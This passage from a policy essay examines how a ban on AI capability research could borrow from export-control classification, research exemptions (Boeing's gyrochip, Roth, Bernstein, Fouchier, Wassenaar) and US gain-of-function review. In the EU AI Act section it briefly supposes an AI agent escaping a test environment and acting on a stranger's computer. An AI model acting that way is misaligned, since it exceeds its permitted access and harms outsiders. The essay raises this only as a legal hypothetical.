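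A released pump must still go through step 5, where a lighter entry covers parts for civil aircraft and the exporter applies the definition again. For some items, the exporter applies it three times, once under the State Department's version and twice under Commerce's. The second pass can matter, as it does for a gasket used only in one lightly controlled class of tractor. That gasket is not released as an equivalent part unless an ordinary pickup truck in production also uses it.

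Two engineers with the drawings should agree on the result for each pump, and they have not yet needed to know who wants to buy it.

### Getting an answer in advance

Exporters normally classify their own goods and bear the risk of getting it wrong. In 2024 the aerospace company RTX agreed to pay $200 million over 750 violations, some of which arose because it had failed to establish the proper jurisdiction and classification, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *$200 million penalty for hundreds of export violations*. The State Department suspended half the sum on condition that RTX spend it on compliance.

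An exporter in doubt can ask the government first. The Commerce deadlines below come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 750.2 Processing of Classification Requests and Advisory Opinions*.

| Request | Who answers | What it settles | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification request | Commerce | Which entry on the Commerce list, if any, describes the item | 14 calendar days |
| Advisory opinion | Commerce | Other questions about how its regulations apply | 30 calendar days |
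| Commodity jurisdiction request | State, consulting Defense and Commerce | Which department controls the item | None fixed, but the applicant may ask for faster handling after 45 days |

Actual times have been longer. In fiscal 2004 the Bureau completed 4,400 classifications, taking 32 days on average. Licence reviews averaged 36 days, down from 44 the year before, though officials conceded that most of the improvement came from a new way of counting days. A licence took 11 days on average when Commerce decided alone and 38 when it consulted other agencies, as it did in 92 percent of cases. The Bureau approved 13,058 applications that year and denied 272, so delay was a greater risk than refusal for an ordinary exporter.

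In an interim rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2010) also made clear that nobody may rely on its classifications or advisory opinions as proof that Commerce, rather than another agency, has jurisdiction over an item. The current text is still awkward on this point. Section 750.2 states that a response will tell the exporter whether the item is subject to Commerce's regulations, while the Bureau of Industry and Security's *§ 748.3 Classification requests and advisory opinions* states that a classification does not determine this.

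Two earlier findings help explain the disclaimer. In 2001 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce and State had not clearly settled which of them controlled almost a quarter of the missile-technology items the United States had agreed to control. A year later it found that Commerce had wrongly classified some State-controlled items as its own because it rarely consulted State or Defense before ruling. An exporter who relied on Commerce's classification could therefore lack the right licence.

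When agencies disagree over a licence, the chair of an interagency Operating Committee decides, and an agency that objects has five days to appeal to a more senior committee. Further appeals go to a cabinet-level board and then to the President. The whole process is supposed to take no more than 90 days. Jurisdiction disputes follow a separate procedure that ends in a State Department determination. If a manufacturer argues that its part qualifies for none of the ordinary releases but still shouldn't be controlled, Commerce, Defense and State must all agree before the Bureau can release it, so any one of them can keep a harmless part under control.

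### Boeing and the gyrochip

The QRS-11 is a rotation sensor about an inch across that sold for less than $2,000. The French firm Thales put three in a backup flight instrument for Boeing airliners. The sensor also helped guide the Maverick missile, and the State Department had ruled on 30 July 1993 that the sensor was a military item. Between 2000 and 2003, Boeing sent 94 jets containing the sensor abroad without State Department licences, 19 of them to China (The Seattle Times, *Boeing pays $15 million fine*, 2006).

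Boeing had reason to know there was a problem. Thales apparently told the company in 2000 that the chip needed an export licence, according to the law firm Barnes Richardson's *Prudence a Necessity on Export Control Issues* (2005). The maker's website also described the chip as significant military equipment that required a State Department licence, according to FlightGlobal's *US State Department alleges violations concerning export of micro-electromechanical technology in airliners*.

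The State Department held that the chip made the instrument a military item, and that the instrument in turn made the whole airliner one. Its regulations set no minimum share of military content below which a civil product was exempt. Another law firm, Gibson Dunn (2006), noted that the chip accounted for a tiny fraction of the airliner's cost and that more than 80 percent of the chips reportedly went into commercial products.

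Boeing replied in August 2003 that the chip was not a military item and that the State Department had no jurisdiction. Its executives also argued that an enemy could get the chip more easily than by buying a $60 million jet and taking apart the flight box. The export statute gave Boeing's position some support. One provision, which Gibson Dunn (2008) later described, gave Commerce control of standard civil aircraft equipment that aviation regulators had certified and that was integral to an aircraft. But it applied only to exports to "non-controlled" countries, so it probably helped Boeing least with the sales to China.

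Boeing kept exporting after the State Department told it to stop. In September 2003, executives from China Southern Airlines came to Seattle to collect two 737s and learned that the sale needed a presidential waiver. President George W. Bush signed one after Boeing's chief executive asked for it. In November, Boeing and Airbus petitioned Secretary of State Colin Powell to resolve the issue.

In January 2004 the State Department conceded most of the dispute. It kept the chip on the munitions list, but jurisdiction could move to Commerce once a manufacturer had built the chip into a standby instrument for civil aircraft. The matching Commerce rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Licensing Jurisdiction for QRS11 Micromachined Angular Rate Sensors* (2004), preserved liability for earlier violations.

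The State Department pursued those violations and also accused Boeing of false statements, including declaring on shipping papers that no licence was needed. In the settlement of March 2006, Boeing paid $15 million of a possible $43 million and accepted an outside compliance officer for two years. It acknowledged the department's authority to decide what counts as a defence item, but it "neither admits nor denies" the allegations, according to the agreement as quoted in Corporate Crime Reporter's *Kid Gloves* (2006). *Kid Gloves* criticised the terms as far too soft for a company with three earlier export settlements. The criticism had some merit as a point about deterrence, since the State Department fined Boeing another $51 million in 2024 for different export violations.

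Boeing largely won the argument about classification but was still penalized for ignoring the ruling. Barnes Richardson advised exporters to obey such rulings "no matter how ill-founded" they seem, and warned that even correct legal advice would not protect them from large fines. An enforcer needs the authority to make companies obey rulings they dispute, because otherwise each company would decide for itself which rulings to follow. But that authority is tolerable only if a company can get a bad ruling corrected quickly, and in Boeing's case the correction was slow and piecemeal.

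The 2004 exemption covered only standby instruments. The State Department widened it in June 2007, after manufacturers began putting the chip in primary flight instruments. The wider exemption depended on Commerce accepting jurisdiction, and Commerce did not amend its rule until November. Export Law Blog's *DDTC Still Can’t Find Its Way With Inertial Navigational Chips* called the chip perhaps the "poster child" for the spread of munitions controls into civil goods. The Bureau removed the special provisions in its 2016 rule, 23 years after the original ruling, and made the sensors subject to the ordinary order of review. It received no public comments on the change.

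The sources disagree about the chip's origin. Barnes Richardson described it as a commercial product that the military adopted because it was cheap, while the Bureau, in its 2016 rule, described it as a military design that civil manufacturers took up. A test based on original purpose would have required officials to settle that history, but the modern release for equivalent parts does not.

### What carries over to research

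A research enforcer can use nearly the same order. For the team whose neural network repair also halved training costs, the enforcer would first ask whether its ban covers this kind of work, then whether the method falls under a listed category or numerical limit, and only then who the researchers are and what they plan to do with it. The researchers' intentions and reputation would therefore neither clear the method early nor cause a harmless study to be classified as capability research.

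Applicants should also be able to get advance rulings that are stronger than those Commerce offers. One ruling should settle both whether the ban applies and which category the work belongs to, and it should bind every agency that could bring a case. It should protect only applicants who disclose the relevant facts. Goodrich and L-3 Communications paid to settle charges that they had left material facts out of a jurisdiction request for a product containing the QRS-11, according to Learn Export Compliance's *Boeing, Goodrich and L-3 Get 22 Million Dollars in QRS-11 Penalties*.

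The releases need more care. A release for methods already in ordinary use would make sense, because it achieves little to stop one more laboratory from using a method that everyone has. Releases based on the developer's knowledge would work as badly as a purpose rule, because the discovery that the ban was meant to stop could qualify for release on the strength of the neural network team's honest early documents.

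Export control comes closest to research when it deals with know-how, although it does not cover most published and fundamental research. For many entries on the control list, it controls only the "required" technology, meaning the portion peculiarly responsible for reaching the controlled performance. The Bureau's example is a product controlled at 400 megahertz and above. Techniques A, B and C can make a 399-megahertz version, but reaching 400 also takes D and E, so only D and E are required technology.

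An enforcer could use the same test to split the neural network project, but a ban on work that would "materially advance" AI doesn't include a numerical threshold. The Bureau can separate D and E from the rest because it has a threshold, 400 megahertz, and knows which techniques reach it.

The bigger difference is timing. An official can measure a fuel pump's flow, compare it with the civil version's and still stop the shipment. The regulations extend this comparison to software, whose form they define as its design, logic flow and algorithms, so an official could also compare a finished training program with existing ones. But by the time a research team has a finished algorithm to compare, it has already made the discovery, and the enforcer can only try to control who learns of it.

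## Exempting basic, published and defensive research

Many bans, like US export control, exempt some research on the subjects they cover. Restricting results that anyone can already read achieves little. Scientists also work faster when they can check and build on one another's findings, and a government that wants to slow a rival rarely wants to slow its own laboratories. Other exemptions exist because people who defend against a weapon have to study it.

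Drafters have used four main tests to decide which projects qualify. The neural network team whose repair also halved the cost of training would pass most of them:

| Test | What the enforcer checks | Result for the neural network team |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Whether the researchers intend to publish and are free to | Exempt, if it plans to publish |
| Distance from application | Whether the work seeks general knowledge or a practical result | Doubtful, since it wanted a more reliable system |
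| Purpose | Whether the work serves defence, safety or another approved end | Exempt, since its aim was sincere |
| Who does the work | Whether the people and institutions are acceptable | Exempt, unless a partner is on a restricted list |

An AI ban that borrowed these tests unchanged could therefore exempt the discovery it exists to stop.

### The US rule for fundamental research

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was acquiring American technology through universities. A National Academy of Sciences panel found in 1982 that a significant transfer had occurred, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. The Reagan administration's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), usually called National Security Decision Directive 189, cited that finding and set the policy that still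 applies.

The directive defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It contrasts this with proprietary research and with industrial development, design and production. The results of fundamental research are to stay unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control over federally funded work at a university or laboratory, the funding agency has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the money. An official therefore has to make a formal decision early, while the researchers can still turn the project down.

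The directive ends with an exception for restrictions under "applicable U.S. statutes". According to *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a cover memorandum to cabinet officers stressed that agencies could still use such statutes to control unclassified information. Researchers therefore also need an exclusion in the export regulations.

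The Commerce Department's version is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research*. Technology and software from fundamental research fall outside the regulations if the researchers intend to publish them. Several things void the exclusion:

- The researchers accept limits on publication for proprietary or national security reasons. A sponsor may still review a paper to protect patents, if the delay is temporary, or to remove its own confidential information.
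- The government funds the work on specific security terms, such as a right to withhold permission to publish or a bar on foreign participants, and those terms remain unmet.
- The researchers or their employer decide to keep a result secret. The regulations then apply to that result.

The exclusion applies again once the restrictions expire or are lifted. It never covers controlled technology that the researchers receive to do the work.

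An enforcer can check most of this from contracts and grant terms, so few cases are ambiguous. But the test does not depend on how dangerous a result is. The same algorithm is exempt from control if its inventors plan to publish it, but may need a licence if their employer keeps it as a trade secret. This distinction is reasonable for a law about rivals quietly acquiring an advantage, but makes much less sense for a ban on capability research, because publishing a cheaper training method makes it available to every developer.

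The US government has recently added a test of who does the research. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) described the 1985 directive as still in force while funding conditions become stricter. Since April 2026 the Pentagon has barred recipients of its fundamental research awards from collaborating with any organisation on a US restricted list, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Chairman Moolenaar Supports Department of War's Adoption of Sweeping Research Security Prohibition* (2026). The National Science Foundation announced a similar rule in July (House Select Committee on China, 2026). The test keeps barred partners away from equipment, training and unpublished know-how, but they can still read the published research.

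### Roth's plasma project

John Reece Roth taught electrical engineering at the University of Tennessee. In 2004 the US Air Force hired a company he partly owned to develop plasma actuators, devices that use electrically charged gas to control the flight of a small drone. According to the Sixth Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Roth* (2011), Roth signed a subcontract acknowledging that the second phase was subject to export controls, and the contract barred foreign nationals from the project. He nevertheless allowed a Chinese and an Iranian graduate student, both in Knoxville, access to project data and equipment. In May 2006 he took a report and electronic files to China on a lecture trip, against the warning of the university's export control officer, though nobody opened the electronic files there.

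Roth had told the officer that the subject was already in the public domain. On appeal he argued that the data were not yet military, because the upcoming tests would use a commercially available aircraft. The court replied that the controls cover every stage of a project whose final goal is a military drone. It also held that prosecutors had to prove he knew his conduct was unlawful, but not that he knew the items were on the munitions list. The court upheld all 17 convictions, and Roth received a four-year prison sentence, according to the Justice Department.

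The case is poor evidence that the exemption was unclear, because Roth had signed the restrictions that voided it. If a university post or a familiar subject had been enough to qualify, a weapons developer could have escaped control by moving a project onto a campus.

The court's reasoning about stages is harder to apply to other cases. The court could fairly treat early measurements as military because the contract specified a drone. Most research has no such contract, and almost any machine-learning paper could be an early stage of something dangerous. An enforcer that applied the reasoning to research with no documented end product could extend its mandate to the whole field.

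### Bernstein's encryption code

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, devised an encryption method called Snuffle. He described it in a mathematical paper, in English instructions and in source code, the text of a program that people can read and a computer can translate and run. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish. The department answered that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed a licence for all three. He sued in February 1995, and that June the department dropped the requirement for the paper.

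The Commerce Department took over most encryption controls in 1996. Its regulations exempted ordinary software that was publicly available or came from fundamental research, but did not exempt encryption software on either ground, as the Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) explains. Anyone could export a book containing encryption source code, but exporting the same text on a floppy disk required a licence.

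The government argued that source code differs from a blueprint or a recipe because it can control a computer directly. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit rejected this argument in May 1999. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to state ideas precisely, much as mathematicians use equations. It added that computers would soon respond to spoken commands, and that this should not give the government power to license speech. The dissenting judge thought that people didn't use source code for expression often enough to justify striking down the whole scheme.

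The majority also objected to the procedure. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they judged an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy interests. They had 90 days to resolve a case or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review a final refusal.

The court withdrew the ruling in September 1999 so that a larger panel could rehear the case (Ninth Circuit's *Bernstein v. United States Department Of Justice* (1999)). Before the rehearing, the government added a large exception to its regulations and the case returned to the district court, according to cr.yp.to, Bernstein's website. A government lawyer then assured the judge that officials did not want collaborating researchers "sending us an e-mail every time they change something in an algorithm". cr.yp.to's *Crypto Case on Indefinite Hold* (2003) reported that the judge relied on such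 assurances and dismissed the case in 2003 without ruling on the new regulations.

The encryption exemption was too narrow because it left out source code, which cryptographers use to share their ideas. But the government's concern had some merit. Working code, including AI training code, does the same thing no matter who publishes it or why. A research enforcer might reasonably exempt a paper but not working code. It would then need written criteria, a real deadline and court review, all of which the encryption regulations lacked.

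### Fouchier's bird flu paper

In 2011 the virologist Ron Fouchier announced that his team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam had made the H5N1 bird flu virus spread through the air between ferrets. European Union export rules cover technical information about listed pathogens but exempt basic scientific research. To count as basic, research must be "not primarily directed towards a specific practical aim or objective", according to the definition quoted in Charatsis's *Setting the Publication of «Dual-use Research» Under the Export Authorisation Process*.

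American officials sent Fouchier's H5N1 paper to scientific advisers, but the Dutch government demanded an export licence before he could publish it in Science, an American journal. He said his team would never apply for one, according to CIDRAP News' *Fouchier plans to flout Dutch export law, publish H5N1 study*. Publishing without one could have meant six years in prison. He applied under protest on 24 April 2012 and received the licence three days later.

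Erasmus then challenged the requirement in court. Fouchier argued that he wanted to understand the genetic principles of airborne spread. He also claimed the exemption for public information, because other scientists had published the techniques from 2000 onwards and had identified the mutations in earlier pandemic viruses. But elsewhere he had promoted the study's practical value for surveillance, vaccines and drugs. Koos van der Bruggen, who had helped develop the Dutch biosecurity code of conduct, called this "not so coherent" in an interview for Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015).

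The district court ruled for the government in September 2013. It held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", that courts should read exceptions strictly, and that scientists have no right to decide whether their own work is basic (CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* (2013)).

The point about self-classification is sound, since otherwise the control would be voluntary. The reasoning about a practical goal is weaker, because nearly every experiment tries to make something happen, and the exemption would then protect little beyond theory and observation. Fouchier's reading would exempt too much, because a scientist can find a general question behind almost any project. The exemption is unclear if reasonable people can read it as covering almost all research or almost none. Van der Bruggen wondered whether fundamental research still exists in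 the life sciences.

In July 2015 the Amsterdam appeal court annulled the judgment on procedural grounds without settling what the exemptions meant, because Fouchier already had his licence and a ruling could not improve his position. Van der Bruggen reported the common view that scientists still needed licences and that anyone who objected should sue before applying. Few scientists will do that when the licence takes three days and the lawsuit takes years. An enforcer should let applicants accept a ruling under protest and still appeal it, or its unclear exemptions will stay unclear.

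The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences had advised setting up a permanent commission that scientists could consult during a project. The government declined in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. Van der Bruggen objected that neither office was independent.

### Software for breaking into computers

The Wassenaar Arrangement is a group of about 40 countries that agree on common export control lists. In December 2013 they added systems, software and technology for creating or delivering "intrusion software", but not intrusion software itself. Intrusion software evades a computer's monitoring or defeats its protections in order to take or alter data, or to run someone else's instructions. The main targets of the new controls were companies that sold spyware to repressive governments.

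Security researchers use the same know-how as attackers. Someone who finds a flaw in a phone often writes a short program to prove that an attacker could exploit it, then sends the details privately to the manufacturer. The usual exemptions for public information and basic research were little help, because a careful researcher keeps the flaw secret until a fix is ready. A researcher might therefore have needed a licence to warn a foreign manufacturer privately, but not to publish the details to everyone, including attackers.

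When the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed its version of the rule in May 2015, many researchers and companies objected. Google warned that it might need thousands of licences, since its engineers discuss flaws with colleagues and outside researchers in many countries. Officials replied that they did not want to control research into flaws. That was probably true, but the text covered technology for developing intrusion software, which can include a good explanation of a flaw. The Bureau shelved its proposal and the United States went back to negotiate.

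The Wassenaar countries' original exemptions were too narrow for defensive work because they depended on openness, and correcting this took four years. In December 2017 the countries exempted technology that people exchange for "vulnerability disclosure" or "cyber incident response". They defined disclosure partly by its recipient, who must be responsible for fixing the flaw or coordinating the fix. Sending a phone exploit to the phone's manufacturer qualifies, but selling it to a spyware company doesn't. This test suits an enforcer better than one based on good intentions, because an official can check who received a message.

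### Secret from birth

Fundamental research is unrestricted unless an official classifies it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress rewrote in 1954, sets the opposite default for data on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons. Such data are restricted from the moment they exist until the government releases them, and lawyers call them "born secret". The government has interpreted the rule to cover even private citizens working from public sources.

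Howard Morland, a freelance writer, worked out the basic design of a hydrogen bomb from unclassified reading, interviews and factory visits, and wrote an article about it for The Progressive, a political magazine. In 1979 the government sued to stop publication. The magazine argued that the information was already public and that the First Amendment protected the article. Officials answered that some of the information was not public, and that assembling scattered facts could itself produce restricted data.

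The trial judge, Robert Warren, accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide but thought it might help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner. He blocked its publication in March 1979. That September, a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by another amateur, Charles Hansen, that described much the same design. The government dropped its case, so no appeals court ruled on the born-secret rule, and The Progressive published the article in November.

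This default has one advantage for research, which is that it covers discoveries nobody foresaw. But an enforcer often can't know that a private discovery exists, and when it sues to suppress one, it reveals that the discovery is probably correct. The rule is also tolerable only for a subject as narrow as nuclear weapon design. If every improvement in machine learning were secret from the moment it was made, students could break the law by improving a model for their coursework.

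### Research under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A separate clause exempts research, testing and development on any AI system before it reaches the market or enters service.

The Act's research exemptions do not expressly exclude the systems it prohibits, such as certain kinds of social scoring, so a laboratory could argue that it may build one for study. Wernick and Meding (2026), in *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms*, read the scientific exemption much more narrowly. They argue that lawmakers put health, safety and fundamental rights ahead of innovation when choosing what to prohibit. A laboratory that builds a prohibited system solely for science might qualify, but one that runs a prohibited system made elsewhere could be liable as a user, because the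 system's maker did not develop it for research. In their view, this leaves "very narrow leeway", perhaps enough to examine such systems.

Publication can also end the exemption. Researchers often post their models on public websites, and even a free download can count under the Act as making a product available on the market. In the United States, by contrast, an intention to publish helps keep research outside export control. However, the Act covers only supply in the course of a commercial activity, and a university researcher may not be engaged in one. Wernick and Meding expected a broad reading of "commercial" but conceded that enforcers were unlikely to prioritise research organisations.

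A dispute arose in 2026 over whether the exemption covers a developer's internal testing. The argument for coverage is that the Act names testing before release, and the European Commission has described research, testing and development before release as outside the law. Wernick and Meding noted that the clause seems to protect a company's internal development work.

The case against exemption starts with the phrase "putting into service", which includes supplying a system for the developer's own use. A company that tests a model for a week is probably exempt. If its engineers then rely on the model every day to write software, the company may have put it into service without selling it to anyone. The pre-release clause also doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, meaning outside a laboratory or simulation. If an AI agent escapes a test environment and acts on a stranger's computer,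 a regulator can call that a real-world test, though the developer can reply that it never planned one. The text doesn't clearly settle this, and the Commission has acknowledged that the research exemptions need guidelines.

The dispute matters more for a research ban than for a product law because a dangerous system can exist before anyone sells it. An exemption that lasts until release would cover the whole period in which the enforcer could have stopped it from being built.

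### Would people abuse an exemption for safety research?

AI companies already do safety research, and if that name alone were enough for an exemption, some would probably use it for other work too. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has this weakness. It permits dangerous agents for "prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes" but sets no quantities and provides no inspectors. The Soviet Union joined it and then ran a huge weapons programme, partly behind a civilian organisation called Biopreparat.

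The Chemical Weapons Convention also permits defensive work but attaches conditions. A country may make the most strictly controlled chemicals for protective purposes at one small facility, plus a second that may produce no more than 10 kilograms a year. It must declare both and admit inspectors. These limits can't stop a government that hides an entire weapons programme, but they make it hard to run one inside a declared defensive laboratory. Three similar conditions could apply to AI safety research.

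The first is registration, in which a team would file its question, methods and members before starting, and update the file if the work changed. An enforcer could then compare the results with a dated plan. Registration has to be quick, or it becomes a licence in effect. It also doesn't address results that honest researchers didn't expect, since the neural network team would have registered truthfully.

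A limit on scale would stop a company from training a leading model and calling it an experiment. The approval threshold and chip limit that Scher and colleagues proposed could set this limit, and would let a team use unmonitored hardware worth up to about $500,000 at 2025 prices. Some failures may appear only in larger models, so the enforcer would need to permit tests on existing ones and license other work above the limit. The limit also wouldn't restrict methods that a team finds with small networks.

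Restricted release deals with those. The team could publish its account of the failure but would first send the enforcer anything that makes training cheaper. This slows publication and loses some of the checking that open science provides. An American university would also need to write the terms carefully, because accepting limits on publication can void the fundamental research exclusion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's regulation makes an allowance for researchers who voluntarily submit work to US government review and release it as that review allows, but it has no such general allowance for review by an international body.

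The power to delay a paper also needs limits. In Bernstein's case, the Ninth Circuit panel took three from earlier Supreme Court decisions on censorship. The delay must be brief and fixed in advance, a court must be able to review it promptly, and the censor must go to court and prove its case. Judges disagree about whether the third limit always applies, but it suits an enforcer with a narrow mandate because the paper can then be published if the enforcer does nothing.

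The enforcer must also choose who may read the restricted results. In the Wassenaar revision, the natural recipient was the company that could fix the flaw. In AI, that company may also be the developer best placed to use any cheaper training method the results describe. If the diagnosis of the flaw can be separated from the method, the company should receive only the diagnosis.

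## Judging what an experiment is likely to produce: lessons from biosecurity review

A project that qualifies for no exemption may still be hard to classify, because some bans depend on a result that does not exist yet. If a rule bans making a virus spread more easily, a reviewer has to predict from a written plan how the new virus would spread, and whether the experiment may go ahead depends on that prediction. An enforcer of a ban on capability research would often be in the same position. For example, a reviewer could have flagged the neural network team's proposal only by predicting that the repair would also make training cheaper.

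US officials have been asking scientists for such forecasts about pathogens since the 2000s, and they have changed the question several times.

### What reviewers have had to predict

In 2004 a National Research Council committee chaired by the geneticist Gerald Fink published *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, usually called the Fink report. It proposed that experts review seven kinds of "experiments of concern" before anyone carried them out or published them. An experiment belonged on the list if it would:

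- show how to make a vaccine ineffective
- make a pathogen resistant to useful drugs
- make a pathogen more harmful, or a harmless microbe harmful
- make a pathogen spread more easily
- change which species a pathogen can infect
- help a pathogen escape detection
- help someone turn a biological agent or toxin into a weapon

The list describes results rather than pathogens or techniques, so it can cover a microbe that nobody has heard of yet. But the word "would" assumes that reviewers know how an experiment will turn out. Later policies mostly asked what reviewers could "reasonably anticipate", and they differed in what the reviewers had to anticipate:

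| Policy | Research covered | What reviewers had to predict |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 federal policy, extended to institutions in 2014 | Seven kinds of experiment on 15 listed agents | Whether others could directly misapply the results to do serious harm |
| 2014 funding pause | Influenza, SARS and MERS viruses | Whether a virus would become more harmful to mammals, or spread better among them, by the respiratory route |
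| 2017 funding framework | Pathogens that could cause a pandemic | Whether the work would yield an enhanced pathogen likely both to spread widely among people and to make them very ill |
| 2024 policy | A longer list of agents, plus any pathogen that might be made into a pandemic threat | Whether the work would have one of several listed effects, or produce a pathogen with greater pandemic potential |
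| 2025 executive order | Any infectious agent or toxin | Whether the work would achieve one of seven outcomes and could have significant consequences for society |

The 2012 policy let officials classify a project or end its funding if milder measures were not enough (Federation of American Scientists, 2012). The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* described the policy's list of 15 agents when the government extended the policy to institutions. The list made the first step easy because a reviewer could look up the pathogen. It did not include the coronavirus that causes Covid-19, which nobody had discovered yet.

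The 2017 framework had no such list, but its double test could miss dangerous pathogens with a low fatality rate. Zimmer and Mueller (2022) reported that government advisers wanted to extend review to such pathogens because Covid kills a small share of the people it infects. The Government Accountability Office found in 2023 that the framework never explained how likely an outcome had to be before reviewers should "reasonably anticipate" it. Staff at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, decided which proposals to send to a higher committee, and one critic told The Spokesman-Review that the process was "kind of a black box".

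The 2024 policy answered some of these complaints. Marc Lipsitch gave it an A minus and called it "a lot clearer and more specific", according to Zimmer and Mueller (2024). COGR, an association of research institutions, objected that it would "vastly" expand the work that needed review. Neither assessment was tested, because President Trump signed the executive order that displaced the policy on 5 May 2025, the day before the policy was due to take effect.

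### The July 2026 definition

The U.S. Government policy of July 2026 implements that order. It bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", which has to meet two conditions. First, the work seeks, achieves or has "a substantial risk of achieving" at least one of these outcomes:

1. making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms, meaning hypothetical life built from mirror-image molecules
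2. disrupting a useful immune response to the agent or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it
3. making the agent resistant to useful treatments or preventive measures, or better able to evade detection
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to disseminate
5. altering which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a human, animal or plant population more susceptible to it
7. generating or reconstructing an eradicated or extinct agent

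Second, the work "could result in significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines these as substantial harm to public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similar critical system. Its examples include a surge in hospital admissions that impairs the health system, and trade losses in an important farm product. Information can also cause such harm.

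Most of the seven outcomes come from the Fink report, but they now apply to a very wide range of organisms. A biological agent is almost any microbe, or part of one, that can harm a living thing or spoil food, water or equipment. A study that changed which plants a garden fungus infects could meet the first condition. The second condition therefore has to exclude most ordinary biology, and it depends on the word "could", which the policy doesn't tie to any probability.

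A second tier, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that "could potentially result" in one of the seven outcomes and could have the same consequences. The policy adds two categories that depend largely on where the work happens and who does it:

| Category | Federal funding |
|---|---|
| Dangerous gain-of-function research | Prohibited |
| Potential dangerous gain-of-function research | Allowed after an independent body reviews it to ensure that it is not in the first category |
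| Research in a country of concern, or elsewhere abroad by a person or institution of concern | Prohibited |
| Other risky research in a country with inadequate oversight | Allowed after an assessment of the threat and of the institution's oversight |

The potential tier is mainly for referral, since reviewers must determine whether a project belongs in the prohibited tier. But a project that passes stays under annual review, so it also becomes controlled research. The policy's glossary is confusing on this point because it describes the safety plan that each such project needs as "not a plan on how to allow" potential dangerous research, although the funding table allows such research after review.

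Purely computational work is outside the ban unless it involves an entity of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a new biological agent, and the policy applies only when a proposal includes plans to make the agent. This gives the biology enforcer a visible step at which to intervene. A ban on AI capability research could not copy the exclusion, because the work it covers is computational.

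### Where the wording leaves the forecast open

The policy comes closest to stating a probability in its definition of "has the potential". Relevant experts would have to expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood". They need not be confident that it will happen, but a technically possible outcome that is "highly unlikely" does not count. Two virologists who both put the chance of an outcome at 3 percent could still classify the project differently, because one might call that non-trivial and the other highly unlikely.

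The 2026 policy also attaches the definition to the wrong phrase, "has the potential". The 2024 policy used nearly the same sentence to explain "reasonably anticipated", the test for its own categories. In the 2026 policy, "has the potential" helps determine which institutions need a review committee and when some researchers should halt, but the definitions of the two tiers depend instead on "substantial risk" and "could potentially", which the policy doesn't define.

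A sensible reading would start the potential tier at a non-trivial likelihood and end it at a substantial risk. An agency that set those thresholds at 1 and 20 percent would refer a project with a 10 percent chance of a listed outcome, while an agency that set them at 1 and 5 percent would prohibit it. These figures are invented, but the policy doesn't rule out either pair.

A footnote to the definition makes matters worse by adding an instruction to weigh any contribution to medicines or vaccines against the possible harm. This mixes a value judgment about whether a vaccine is worth the risk into a scientific forecast of whether a virus will become more transmissible. Two reviewers who expect an experiment to produce the same virus may then classify it differently because one of them values the vaccine more. An enforcer with a narrow mandate should keep that weighing out of the classification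 and leave it to whoever can grant exceptions.

### Following a proposal through review

A proposal goes through five steps:

1. The lead scientist decides whether the project meets either definition and attests to the answer in writing.
2. If it may meet one, the scientist and a committee at the institution write an initial analysis of risks and benefits before applying. The committee needs at least five members with relevant expertise and no conflict of interest.
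3. A designated official certifies that the application is truthful, and the institution attests that the scientist classified the project correctly.
4. The funding agency checks the attestations on every proposal it is considering and looks for risky projects that the scientists missed. If it may fund a potentially dangerous one, the scientist and the committee prepare a full assessment and a plan to change the experiments so that they stay outside the ban.
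5. A single independent body for the whole government reviews the plan and makes a recommendation, and the agency decides.

The independent body should finish its review within 90 days "to the extent practicable", so a review can take longer without breaking a rule. Agency heads can request a 30-day review if the benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared emergency.

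The committee checks each funded project at least once a year. If the work may have become dangerous gain-of-function research, the scientist has to stop and report it within 24 hours. For a smaller increase in risk, the scientist should stop and notify the funder, but the policy doesn't specify a number of hours.

The biggest weakness is the first step, because the independent body sees a project only if the scientist or the agency flags it. The body may audit up to 25 percent of negative attestations each year, chosen at random, but it could audit none. If four scientists wrongly cleared their own work, even an audit of the full 25 percent would have about a one in three chance of including none of them.

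The heavy penalties partly make up for that. A scientist or institution can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life-science money for up to five years. The policy also makes compliance "material" to payment under the False Claims Act, a fraud law that lets the government recover three times its losses.

Some of these penalties apply to a failure to "recognize and report" a dangerous result that nobody anticipated. It is fair to require scientists to report what they notice, but this wording could also punish a scientist who honestly misread a result. Reporting too much carries no matching penalty, so a cautious university will probably send the independent body many harmless projects, which will make the 90-day target harder to meet.

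### Missed deadlines and early reactions

The executive order required a new policy by 2 September 2025. Britschgi (2025) reported in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research* that the deadline passed without one. The policy is dated 20 July 2026, and the government released it on 28 July, more than ten months late.

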